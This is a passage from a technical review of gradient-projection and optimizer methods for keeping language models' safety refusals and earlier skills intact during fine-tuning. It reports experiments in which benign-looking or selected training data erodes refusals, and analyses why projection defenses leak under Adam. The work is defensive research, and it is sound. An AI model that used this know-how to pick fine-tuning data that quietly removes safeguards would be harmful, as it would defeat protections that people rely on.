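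This abstract may be hard to find because it circulated under the wrong title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026). The preprint entry now describes the method of that name, which writes prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The original announcement, as reproduced in PulseAugur's *New geometric framework predicts AI alignment collapse during fine-tuning*, already paired that title with the alignment abstract, so the mix-up probably dates from the first posting.

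### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested the low-rank condition by computing gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe responses. They compressed the gradient of each weight matrix into 4,096 random combinations of its entries and calculated the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix. The eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix. A matrix estimated from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the steep decline among those 100 is better evidence of concentration than the zeros after them.

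Their other experiment tested whether the Fisher matrix predicts which datasets damage safety. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the parameters. For each trained model they computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ, where δ is the compressed change in a weight matrix over the whole run. The score is twice the damage the second-order formula predicts. They had another language model rate the trained models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

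| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all parameters | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all parameters | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
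| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all parameters were trainable, the overlap score mostly separated damaging data from benign data. The two bad-advice datasets scored about as high as the explicitly harmful one, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on these examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their overlap score was not clearly different from those of the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression added noise or that Alpaca is too diverse. The exception is a problem for the theory, which is meant to explain why harmless-looking data can break refusals.

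With LoRA, they found no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide, or that predicting LoRA's effects requires the curvature of the new-task loss. They also write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but the table has two small exceptions. Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on summaries and on GSM8K, just below its original 1.11.

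The experiments don't test the quartic law. Each run has one harmfulness score, taken at the end of training, so there is no curve to compare with t⁴ or t². Springer and colleagues call the second-order calculation needed for the curvature coupling computationally prohibitive. The overlap score reflects where the parameters ended up, which could have resulted from an initial conflict just as well as from bending. No run used projection, so the table contains no evidence about null-space defenses.

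Springer and colleagues also argue that quartic growth explains why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. Sudden collapse is weak evidence for any particular exponent, because even a smooth rise in the protected loss can make behavior appear to change abruptly when the model's most likely token changes.

Guo and colleagues tested more directly whether low conflict at the start is enough. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in their benchmark. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples then raised compliance to 83%. When they chose the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled the gradient of harmful training data, compliance still reached 54%. Another selection method gave 62%. For a model with more safety training, the examples this method chose raised compliance to 71%, compared with 63% for random examples.

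This supports the warning against relying on the initial gradients. It doesn't establish that bending was the cause, because the conflict was low but not zero, and the gradient of harmful training data is only a proxy for the sensitive subspace. As in Springer and colleagues' experiments, the training used no projection.

Guo and colleagues also found that the Fisher matrix changes quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, its largest eigenvalue for safety rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the final layer, while the corresponding value for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Their estimate uses the gradients of stored refusals, and these gradients tend to grow as the refusals become less likely, so some of the increase may result from the lost refusals. The measurement also tracks only the size of the curvature, so it does not show how far the sensitive subspace rotates.

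### Training with a fixed projection

Testing the claim about null-space defenses requires training with one, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*. They collected the inputs that harmful requests produce at certain linear layers of the original model. Like Adam-NSCL, they then confined the updates to directions along which these inputs have very small components, and they kept those directions fixed throughout fine-tuning. Their full method also penalizes changes in activations, but they report separate results for the projection alone.

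At the default settings (5,000 examples, three passes and one example per batch), a run has 15,000 steps. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over separate runs on movie-review sentiment, news topics and mathematics problems.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed projection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% |
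| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% |

A fixed projection can evidently prevent most of the damage over thousands of steps, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that such defenses fail. It also made Llama-3-8B less accurate on the mathematics problems (62.3%, compared with 71.1% after ordinary fine-tuning).

Curvature may not explain the unsafe answers that remained after projection. The model may have given some of them before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues also applied the projection to only one type of weight matrix, the one that writes each feed-forward block's output back into the model's main stream of activations. Updates to the other matrices could still change the inputs to the protected ones. Peng and colleagues argue that constraining weights is insufficient because activations can shift, which this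 partial projection allows. Wang and colleagues proved that if every layer met the condition exactly, the inputs on the stored requests would stay fixed.

Harm can also arise outside the measured directions. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests for other systems, on harmless instructions and tracked how far their activations moved within a safety subspace fixed at the start. WildGuard's activations moved least within its subspace, yet its refusals fell from 35% to 5%, or from seven to one on a test of 20 requests. The result is only suggestive because the test was small and distances in different models' activations may not be comparable.

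The choice of optimizer also complicates the test by Peng and colleagues. Their algorithm projects the gradient, but their experiments use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately. This rescaling can restore some of the component that the projection removed, so that the model moves in the protected directions.

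## Does the optimizer apply the projection it was given?

The drift bounds in the earlier sections assume that the parameters move by exactly the projected step. That holds for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or AdamW. These optimizers average the gradient over time and rescale it separately for each parameter. If a developer projects the gradient and then passes it to Adam, the resulting step is generally not orthogonal to the reference gradient. The protected loss can then change at first order, even if every projected gradient was orthogonal to the reference gradient.

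### Adam's two running averages

Let hₜ be the gradient that Adam receives at step t. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)hₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)hₜ²

The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, v, averages their squares. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, these averages reach back about 10 and 1,000 steps. Both start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for their small early values. The displacement is then

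u = −η m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large has a large √v, so Adam shrinks its steps relative to those of other parameters.

Momentum averages past gradients, and an average of vectors orthogonal to g is also orthogonal to g. Momentum therefore preserves orthogonality if the protected directions stay fixed and every gradient in the average was projected, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning*. But if the developer refreshes the reference gradient, the average still contains gradients that were projected against earlier references. In the valley example, the first projected step (0.2, −0.1) has a dot product of 0.048 with the gradient at the next point. If momentum repeats this step, the update is slightly non-orthogonal to the current reference gradient, even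 if the developer refreshes the reference at every step.

The first moment may also contain unprojected gradients from before the new task began. With β₁ = 0.9, their component along g shrinks by a tenth at each step. Without rescaling, the model moves along g by a total of nine times the product of the initial component and the learning rate. The developer can prevent this by clearing the first moment or projecting it once.

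**Rescaling.** Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −1), so their dot product is zero. If past gradients were ten times larger for the first parameter than for the second, Adam might rescale the two entries by 0.1 and 1. With a learning rate of 1, the displacement is then (−0.1, 1). Its dot product with the reference gradient is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so to first order the protected loss rises by 0.9.

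If the factors were 1 and 0.1 instead, the protected loss would fall by 0.9. Rescaling errors can thus help or harm the old behavior, and they may partly cancel over a long run. There is no error if all the factors are equal or if the reference gradient involves only one parameter. Clipping the length of the whole gradient causes no such error because it multiplies every entry by the same number.

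Liu and colleagues describe the error from rescaling and finite steps as higher-order, but in the example, rescaling alone causes a first-order error, because the 0.9 is proportional to the learning rate. Like the error from stale gradients, this error adds up to the same total when the developer takes more, shorter steps.

**Weight decay.** AdamW also multiplies every parameter by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant. This adds −ηλθ to the displacement, which is generally not orthogonal to g. In a protected linear layer, it shrinks the response to every old input. Decay alone shrinks the weights by 0.3% over 15,000 steps with η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.01, and by 26% over 10,000 steps with η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1.

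Liu and colleagues tested their projection with weight decay of λ = 0.01 on a sequence of image and text tasks. Performance on earlier tasks fell by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 11.9 points for ordinary training. But at the learning rates and step counts of their main experiments, this much decay would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% over all fifteen tasks. A developer therefore can't learn much from this test about stronger decay.

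### Projecting Adam's output

Saha and Roy (2023) ran into the problem in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* when they trained an agent to play Atari games one after another. They used GPM and their own variant of it, scaled gradient projection, which removes only part of the component along less important directions. In a test with three games, when the projected gradients went through Adam, the agent forgot each game while learning the next under both methods. Its total normalized reward stayed around 1, about the same as with no protection. An agent that remembered all three games would have reached 3.

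Saha and Roy's algorithm, Adam-GP, lets Adam update both averages and compute its output from the raw gradient, and only then applies the projection. In the example above, projecting the displacement (−0.1, 1) against (1, 1) leaves (−0.55, 0.55), which is orthogonal again. The projection also removes any leftover momentum along the protected directions. Weight decay has to come before the projection too, or it will add a component back along those directions.

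With Adam-GP, the agent largely kept its performance across six games of 10 million steps each. The scaled method accumulated 12% more reward than GPM, whose stricter projection slowed learning in the later games. The contrast with the three-game test is good evidence that the optimizer caused the earlier failure.

Projecting Adam's output can increase the new-task loss. Sun and colleagues' proof that the projected step is the best available direction holds for plain gradient descent but not under Adam's rescaling. Suppose the new-task gradient is (−2, −1), the reference gradient is (1, 1) and the scaling factors are again 0.1 and 1. Without momentum, Adam's displacement is (0.2, 1), and projection turns it into (−0.4, 0.4). The linear estimate of the change in new-task loss is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is an increase.

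It is possible to avoid this by subtracting a multiple of the reference gradient before the rescaling, with the multiple chosen so that the rescaled result is orthogonal. If D stands for the rescaling, the step is

u = −ηD(h − cg), where c = (g·Dh)/(g·Dg)

In the example, this gives about (0.09, −0.09), which is orthogonal to the reference gradient and lowers the new-task loss by 0.09. Without momentum, a step of this form never raises the new-task loss at first order.

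### Larger steps in the protected directions

Projection also changes Adam's second moment, which can weaken the protection. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*. They study projections that remove a fraction α of the gradient's component along a protected direction. They usually use α = 0.5, and full projection is α = 1.

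The derivation follows a single direction. Let a be the raw gradient's component along it. After projection, the component is (1 − α)a, and its square is (1 − α)²a². Once the running average settles, the second moment along this direction is (1 − α)² times what it would be without projection. Adam divides by the square root of the second moment, so the effective learning rate along the protected direction grows by a factor of

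1/(1 − α)

This assumes that ε is negligible. For α = 0.5, the second moment should shrink by a factor of 4 and the effective learning rate should double. Hu and colleagues measured both in HOPE, a language model with 256 million parameters. The second moment shrank by a factor of 3.83, and the effective learning rate rose by a factor of 2.14. For eight values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, the measured increase in the effective learning rate was within 8% of the formula's prediction.

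If the protected direction coincides with a single parameter, Adam's per-parameter scaling cancels the projection completely, unless the projection removes the whole gradient component. The first moment shrinks by a factor of 1 − α and the effective learning rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α), so Adam eventually takes the same steps as it would without projection. Complete removal (α = 1) still works because a zero gradient produces no step at any learning rate. Real protected directions mix many parameters, so the cancellation is partial.

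The proposed repair, decoupled moment routing, puts the projected gradient into the first moment and the raw gradient into the second. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues trained HOPE on eight text domains in sequence, including news, books, scientific papers and code comments, with every combination of raw and projected gradients in the two moments. Their forgetting score is the average loss of performance on earlier domains, so lower is better.

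| First moment | Second moment | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 12.6 |
| Raw | Projected | 12.1 |
| Projected | Projected | 11.0 |
| Projected | Raw | 9.1 |

Projecting both inputs achieved less than half the reduction of the decoupled version. Combining a raw first moment with a projected second moment scores 13.4 instead of 12.1 in another table, which appears to cover the same experiment, so it is unclear whether that combination is better or worse than no projection.

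A more direct test kept the first moment projected and changed only the second. Multiplying the raw second moment by (1 − α)², the factor by which projection shrinks it in theory, raised forgetting from 9.1 to 10.8, close to the 11.0 measured with both inputs projected. Scaling the projected second moment up by a factor of about 4.3 lowered forgetting from 11.0 to 9.4. As written, these factors apply to every parameter, so they also change the overall learning rate, and a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting by itself. However, the score for adapting to new domains stayed at 44.9 in all cases, which is some evidence against that explanation.

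Other numbers fit the theory less well. Removing 10% of the protected component cut forgetting from 12.6 to about 10, while increasing the share removed from 10% to 50% in the decoupled version cut it by only another 0.9. Decoupling also reduced forgetting by 0.9 with gradient descent with momentum. That optimizer has no second moment, so the two versions should have been the same. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the first moment without explaining how it arises.

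They then made the sequence harder by choosing domains whose gradients overlapped heavily with the protected directions and, in separate runs, by extending it to sixteen domains. For these runs they added a schedule that weakens the projection as overlap increases. The table includes replay of 0.5% of the old data and FOPNG, a projection method based on the Fisher information matrix.

| Method | Eight domains | Eight domains, high overlap | Sixteen domains |
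|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 | Not reported |
| FOPNG | 10.3 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| Adam-NSCL | 10.7 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Replay | 9.8 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Decoupled, fixed strength | 9.1 | 14.1 | Not reported |
| Decoupled, adaptive strength | 9.1 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

At high overlap, the decoupled version with a fixed strength forgot more than the unprotected model, so fixing the second moment was not enough. The adaptive schedule also reduced forgetting, from 12.6 to 10.8, when both moments received projected gradients. A likely reason is that similar domains benefit from the same updates, which a strong projection blocks. But the schedule measures overlap from squared components, so it can't distinguish helpful updates from harmful ones. If a developer used the schedule to preserve refusals, it would weaken the protection just as much when the new data directly trained the model not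 to refuse.

The comparison may also be unfair to Adam-NSCL. Hu and colleagues group it with methods that feed projected gradients into both moments, but Wang and colleagues' original version projects Adam's output. The comparison may therefore not show how well Saha and Roy's approach would have done.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is exact only for a direction that coincides with one parameter, and they call the larger learning rate one of the contributing mechanisms. Their method requires knowing roughly when one task ends and the next begins. The largest model they tested was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, where decoupling reduced forgetting from 13.2 to 10.5. They also warn that the method would preserve unsafe behavior from earlier training just as well as safe behavior.

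Decoupled routing does not restore first-order orthogonality because the second moment still differs between parameters. In the example with factors 0.1 and 1, the dot product would still be 0.9. A projection that removes only half of the protected component isn't orthogonal even before the optimizer acts on it. A developer who wants the linear term to be zero has to impose that condition on the displacement.

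### What momentum contributes to forgetting

In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) measured how much of the forgetting in ordinary Adam training comes from stored gradients. They trained three small language models to label the sentiment of film reviews, then trained them for 128 steps to label the topics of news articles. Every answer was a single token. None of the runs used projection.

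They split the old-task loss into two parts. For a correct answer y from the set S of old answers,

−log p(y) = −log p(y | S) − log p(S)

The first part measures how well the model chooses among the old answers. The second part, leakage, rises when the total probability of the old answers, called the answer mass p(S), falls. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while the model got better at choosing among the old answers in 16. In three runs with Pythia-410M, the model no longer ranked a correct old answer first for any review, but it still preferred the correct old answer to the wrong one for 63% to 81% of reviews.

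Ruscio and colleagues also split each displacement into two parts. One comes from the stored first moment and the other from the current gradient, with the same rescaling applied to both. In 13 runs, they took the dot product of each part with the gradient of the leakage and added up the results over all steps. In every run, the stored history pushed leakage up and the current gradient pushed it down. These are four of the runs, with changes in nats, the unit of the natural-log loss:

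| Run | History | Current gradient | Remainder | Total change in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, new answer words | +4.59 | −0.68 | +0.62 | +4.54 |
| Pythia-410M, same answer words | +0.67 | −1.13 | +0.60 | +0.14 |
| SmolLM2-135M, new answer words | +1.86 | −0.20 | +0.21 | +1.88 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, new answer words | +11.18 | −2.71 | +2.06 | +10.54 |

The harmful part of the history came from the new task. In the first run in the table, gradients 5 to 16 steps old contributed +3.38 and older ones +1.84, while those up to 4 steps old contributed −0.65. Momentum left over from the sentiment task added only 0.02, so clearing it when the new task began would have had almost no effect. One plausible explanation is that older gradients overshoot and the current gradient corrects for it. Ruscio and colleagues caution that their measurements don't isolate the age of the gradients as the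 cause.

The old-task gradient turned slowly in the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs. The median cosine between its directions at consecutive steps was 0.998 to 0.999, an angle of about three degrees. The stored history turned much faster, with a median cosine of about 0.90. A reference gradient that is a few steps old may therefore still be fairly accurate in such models, even while the displacement changes direction considerably.

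This is a reason for a developer using the one-sided rule to test the displacement. The current gradients in these runs protected answer mass on balance, so a test on them would often have found no conflict while the full displacement did damage. The totals don't measure how much damage would remain with projection, because projecting every gradient would also have changed the history.

Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the history causes forgetting by clearing the first moment partway through training and keeping everything else the same. They rescaled the next displacement to its original length, so only its direction changed. The immediate effect varied between runs. In one SmolLM2 run, the step with the history intact raised the old-task loss by 0.080, while the step after a reset lowered it by 0.036. In another, keeping the history gave the better result.

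After 32 more steps, the reset had lowered the old-task loss in all six Adam runs. In Pythia, the average reduction was 0.127 nats, and the share of reviews for which the model ranked the correct answer first rose by 6.3 percentage points. But a reset also affects how quickly the model learns the new task. When Pythia models were compared at the same new-task loss, the reset changed the old-task loss by +0.004 at one level and −0.026 at another. Most of the apparent benefit may have come from slower learning of the new task.

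### How much of the damage is curvature?

Ruscio and colleagues integrated the old-task gradient along the line from the old parameters to the new ones, then subtracted the linear estimate to separate curvature from the linear term.

In a uniform sample of steps from the Pythia and SmolLM2 runs, 19 steps passed the numerical checks and raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats. The linear term accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them. In the other two, curvature contributed about 50% and 30%, mainly along the direction of the stored history. Both large increases in the Qwen sample were also mostly linear.

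Curvature occasionally made the old-task loss rise when the linear estimate predicted a fall. In a separate experiment on learned associations, the estimated change for one OLMo-1B step was −0.130, but the loss rose by 0.288. Only 4 of the 421 large increases recorded in that experiment were reversals of this kind.

Curvature looks more important over a whole run. The remainder, which combines finite-step effects with numerical error, was positive in all 13 leakage totals and equaled 35% of the total rise in leakage in the median run. In the Pythia run with the same answer words, the linear terms added up to a fall of 0.46, and leakage rose only because of the remainder. Many small curvature terms can add up over a run, as the finite-step bound allows, while linear terms often change sign and cancel.

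Given these results, curvature may not be the cause when a behavior drifts despite projection. If the developer projected gradients before passing them to Adam, the linear term may never have been zero. The developer can check by recording the actual parameter displacement at each step and taking its dot product with a reference gradient recomputed at that step. The finite-step remainder is the change in the behavior, measured on the same examples, that these dot products don't account for.

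Repeating the run with half the learning rate and twice as many steps is a cruder check. It roughly halves the error from curvature and from outdated gradients in the first moment, while the error from rescaling stays about the same. Projecting the displacement, which Ma and colleagues compare with projecting before Adam, removes the optimizer's part of the linear error but leaves the finite-step remainder.

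## How well did these methods hold up over long sequences of tasks?

Researchers have mostly tested gradient projection on sequences of image-classification tasks. A-GEM and OGD greatly reduced forgetting in the early tests, where the tasks were simple or the model was given the task each image came from. On harder tests, A-GEM was sometimes no better than training with no protection against forgetting, and replaying examples stored from earlier tasks usually worked better than using them to project gradients.

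### How researchers measure forgetting

Researchers usually test the model on all the tasks it has seen so far each time it finishes one. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of the sequence. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from the model's best result on each after any previous task to its final result. Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use, is the average change in accuracy on a task since the model finished training on it. For example, if accuracy on the first task is 90% after that task, 92% after the second and 85% after the third, forgetting on the first task is 7 points and backward transfer is −5 points.

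The results also depend on whether the model is given the task each image belongs to. If it is, it usually has a separate output layer for each task and predicts only among that task's classes. With five classes per task, random guessing gives 20% accuracy. If it isn't, a single output layer covers every class, and there may be a hundred to distinguish. Language models are closer to the second case because they use the same output layer over the vocabulary for every task.

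### The first A-GEM results

Chaudhry and colleagues built sequences of 20 tasks, used three to choose settings such as the learning rate, and trained on the other 17. The model trained on each new image once, in batches of ten, and received an identifier for the image's task. In one benchmark, permuted MNIST, each task applies a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of handwritten digits. The other three each split the classes of a larger collection into tasks: CIFAR-100 (small photographs), CUB (birds) and AWA (animals).

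The table gives average accuracy and, in parentheses, forgetting in points. The last column is for a model trained on all the tasks mixed together.

| Benchmark | Stored examples per task | No protection | A-GEM | All tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 250 | 47.9% (51) | 89.1% (6) | 95.3% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 65 | 42.9% (25) | 62.3% (7) | 68.3% |
| Split CUB | 50 | 54.3% (13) | 62.0% (7) | 65.6% |
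| Split AWA | 100 | 30.3% (4) | 44.0% (5) | 64.8% |

GEM scored 89.5% on permuted MNIST and 61.2% on split CIFAR-100, the two benchmarks where Chaudhry and colleagues ran it. Both scores were about the same as A-GEM's.

The AWA result shows why forgetting is a poor measure by itself. The unprotected model lost only 4 points of accuracy to forgetting, but it had learned little to begin with, since guessing gives 20%. A-GEM's 14-point advantage came from learning the tasks better, not from forgetting less.

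Chaudhry and colleagues also compared accuracy on the stored examples with accuracy on test images. On permuted MNIST, A-GEM finished with 99.3% accuracy on the stored examples. Its largest drop on any task was 0.8 points on those examples and 13 points on test images. Training had continued for about 88,000 steps after the first task, so the constraint evidently preserved the answers it covered for a long time. Curvature affects stored and unseen images alike, so it can't easily explain such a large difference. More likely, 250 examples don't represent a task well enough. The loss on the stored examples may still have risen without changing many answers.

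On split CIFAR-100, A-GEM's largest drop was 15 points on both the stored examples and the test images. GEM's was 5 points on the stored examples and 14 on the test images. A-GEM's reference batches were big enough to include the whole memory, so the problem was probably averaging over tasks rather than random sampling. But GEM protected the stored examples better and did hardly any better on new images, so the small memory seems to have mattered more than the averaging.

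A third variant projected the gradient at each step against the gradient for one randomly chosen old task. Its accuracy on old tasks fell by 12 points on split CIFAR-100, compared with 7 for A-GEM and 6 for GEM.

### The first OGD results

Farajtabar and colleagues trained on sequences of five tasks, with five passes through each, or about 30,000 steps per task. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, and A-GEM had a memory of 200 examples. In rotated MNIST, each task turns the digits a further 10 degrees. In split MNIST, each task has two digits and its own output layer. The table shows final accuracy on the first task, followed by the average over all five.

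| Benchmark | No protection | A-GEM | OGD | All tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 60.6% / 79.6% | 85.5% / 89.4% | 79.5% / 88.4% | 93.2% / 91.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | 62.9% / 83.4% | 72.6% / 87.3% | 75.6% / 88.3% | 92.1% / 93.1% |
| Split MNIST | 88.2% / 94.3% | 92.9% / 93.5% | 98.6% / 98.8% | 99.6% / 99.1% |

OGD did almost as well as mixed training on split MNIST, where each task has its own output layer. Later tasks never train the weights that produce the old tasks' final scores, so they can change the old tasks' answers only through the shared layers below. On the other two benchmarks, every task trains the same output layer, and OGD lost much more accuracy on the first task.

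Some of this loss came from storing too few gradients. In a two-task version of rotated MNIST, accuracy on the first task was 76.4% with 20 stored gradients, 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. Farajtabar and colleagues also found that every method failed badly when the tasks were very different, for example when the digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

The OGD experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, and lower rates brought no further improvement. At large learning rates, OGD sometimes performed worse than A-GEM, which is consistent with stale gradients. Stale gradients could still have caused error at 0.001, even though lower rates didn't help, because taking shorter steps along the same path leaves the total error from staleness unchanged.

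### Many tasks or many steps

Training on a sequence of 20 tasks is a different test from training on one very long task. Each new task changes the data and adds another behavior to protect. During one long task, the data and the protected behaviors stay the same, but small errors have more time to accumulate. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model on one dataset mainly needs to know what happens during a long task, which researchers have tested much less.

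Farajtabar and colleagues trained on two permuted MNIST tasks for 20, 40, 80 or 120 passes each, then measured accuracy on the first task. OGD and A-GEM stayed competitive as training got longer, while accuracy without protection against forgetting rose and then fell. If the batch size was still ten, the longest run took about 720,000 steps on the second task, all using gradients measured before that task began.

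Many steps alone are therefore not enough to make projection fail, even with stale gradients. But this case was easy because the network had probably learned the second task long before the end, after which small steps would have moved the parameters little. A harder task that keeps the parameters moving could cause much more drift. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained for longer, with 10 passes on permuted MNIST and 30 on split CIFAR-100, but only without protection or with a method that penalizes changes to important parameters.

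*ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) tested OGD on sequences of 15 tasks, with three passes through each task and a memory of 100 samples per task. It compared OGD with OGD+, which also recomputes gradients for some old examples at the end of each task.

| Benchmark | Method | First task, final accuracy | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | OGD | 38.9% | 82.7% | 4.2 |
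| Permuted MNIST | OGD+ | 74.7% | 85.9% | 1.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | OGD | 41.8% | 77.7% | 16.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | OGD+ | 69.7% | 87.7% | 6.0 |

On permuted MNIST, OGD's accuracy on the first task collapsed, but its average accuracy barely reflected this. Its average was only about 3 points below OGD+'s, while its accuracy on the first task was 36 points lower. On the tenth task, the difference was 2 points. A developer who wants to preserve one early behavior, such as refusals, should check the accuracy on that behavior rather than the average.

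This pattern fits staleness, because the oldest gradients are the most out of date and recomputing them helped the oldest tasks most. As in Abbana Bennani and colleagues' experiments, though, some of the benefit may come from the extra directions that OGD+ protects. A fairer test would replace the old gradients with the same number of new ones.

### A projection against the wrong vector

Yadav and colleagues mainly proposed combining OGD with natural gradients, which are ordinary gradients multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This multiplication makes larger changes to parameters that have little effect on the model's output probabilities. The combined method, ONG, forgot 58.7 points on permuted MNIST and 28.7 on rotated MNIST, far more than OGD.

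They suspect that their ordinary projection doesn't suit the geometry of natural gradients. A more specific problem appears to be that the algorithm multiplies the stored output gradients by the inverse Fisher matrix too, then makes each step orthogonal to the result. To keep an output fixed to first order, the step must instead be orthogonal to the original output gradient.

Suppose an output gradient is (1, 1) and the inverse Fisher matrix multiplies the second entry by ten, so ONG stores (1, 10). The step (10, −1) is orthogonal to this stored vector, but it changes the output by 10 − 1 = 9. Because ONG doesn't make its steps orthogonal to the output gradients themselves, its failure is weak evidence about what happens when first-order orthogonality holds.

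### OGD on harder images

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, tested OGD on harder images, with two passes through each task. They used a small network and split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. Final accuracy on the first six tasks was between 3.6% and 8.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes of a known task. Accuracy on the newest task was 66.0%.

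A much larger network did not improve performance on the early tasks, which ended between 2.6% and 10.8%. On that network, OGD averaged 15.9%, compared with 25.0% for synaptic intelligence, a method that penalizes changes to parameters important in earlier tasks.

The cause of these failures is unclear. Singh and colleagues describe OGD as storing past gradients of the loss, so their version may lack the output gradients that distinguish the original method. On split MNIST, their OGD averaged 68.0%, below both the 75.7% for unprotected training and the 98.8% that Farajtabar and colleagues had reported for OGD. In Singh and colleagues' test, OGD scored only 42.7% on the latest task, which had just two classes, so the model had never learned that task. This failure came from restricting the updates too much rather than from drift.

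Their own method compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones. It leaves the gradient unchanged if it closely matches one of them, discards it if it conflicts with all of them, and projects it otherwise. On Split TinyImageNet, a ten-task benchmark, the method averaged 26.3% accuracy, compared with 20.9% for OGD. Final accuracy on the first task was 24.4%, compared with OGD's 7.5%, but accuracy on the newest task was only 26.3%, compared with OGD's 45.5%. The method may therefore protect earlier tasks partly by learning less from new ones.

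Neither Singh and colleagues nor Yadav and colleagues compared OGD with A-GEM, gradient projection memory or replay, so their recent results give little evidence of how the methods rank today.

### Replay makes better use of the same examples

A-GEM and replay both compute a gradient on stored examples at each step. Replay adds this gradient to the update, so every step is meant to lower the loss on old tasks, whereas A-GEM uses it only to remove any part of the update that conflicts with it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoided replay because they feared overfitting, but Hess and colleagues cite later work, including *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), as evidence that overfitting does less harm than people thought. They also report that replay consistently beat GEM and A-GEM in two large comparisons from 2022.

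Their own experiments used one output layer for all tasks and stored 100 examples per class. In Domain CIFAR-100, each of the five tasks contains new examples of the same 20 broad categories, so the possible answers never change. Split CIFAR-100 adds ten new classes with each of its ten tasks, and the model has to choose among all the classes. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training. Full replay keeps all the old data.

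| Benchmark | A-GEM | Replay | Replay with A-GEM | Replay with GEM | Full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST, three tasks | 65.2% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 36.1% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 23.9% | 52.4% |
| Split CIFAR-100, one pass | 5.0% | 20.7% | 20.5% | 8.5% | 41.2% |

A-GEM reached 62.3% average accuracy on split CIFAR-100 in the original experiments but only 5.0% here, even with more stored examples per task. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the original tasks had five classes instead of ten and the model was given each task's identity. But a model that classified only the latest ten classes correctly could average up to 10%, so 5.0% is consistent with forgetting nearly all the earlier classes.

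A shared output layer explains part of this. Training on new classes tends to raise those classes' scores for every image, including images of old classes. The shared layer can't be the whole explanation, because A-GEM also failed on Domain CIFAR-100, where no new classes appear. Training without any protection reached 35.9% there, almost the same as A-GEM.

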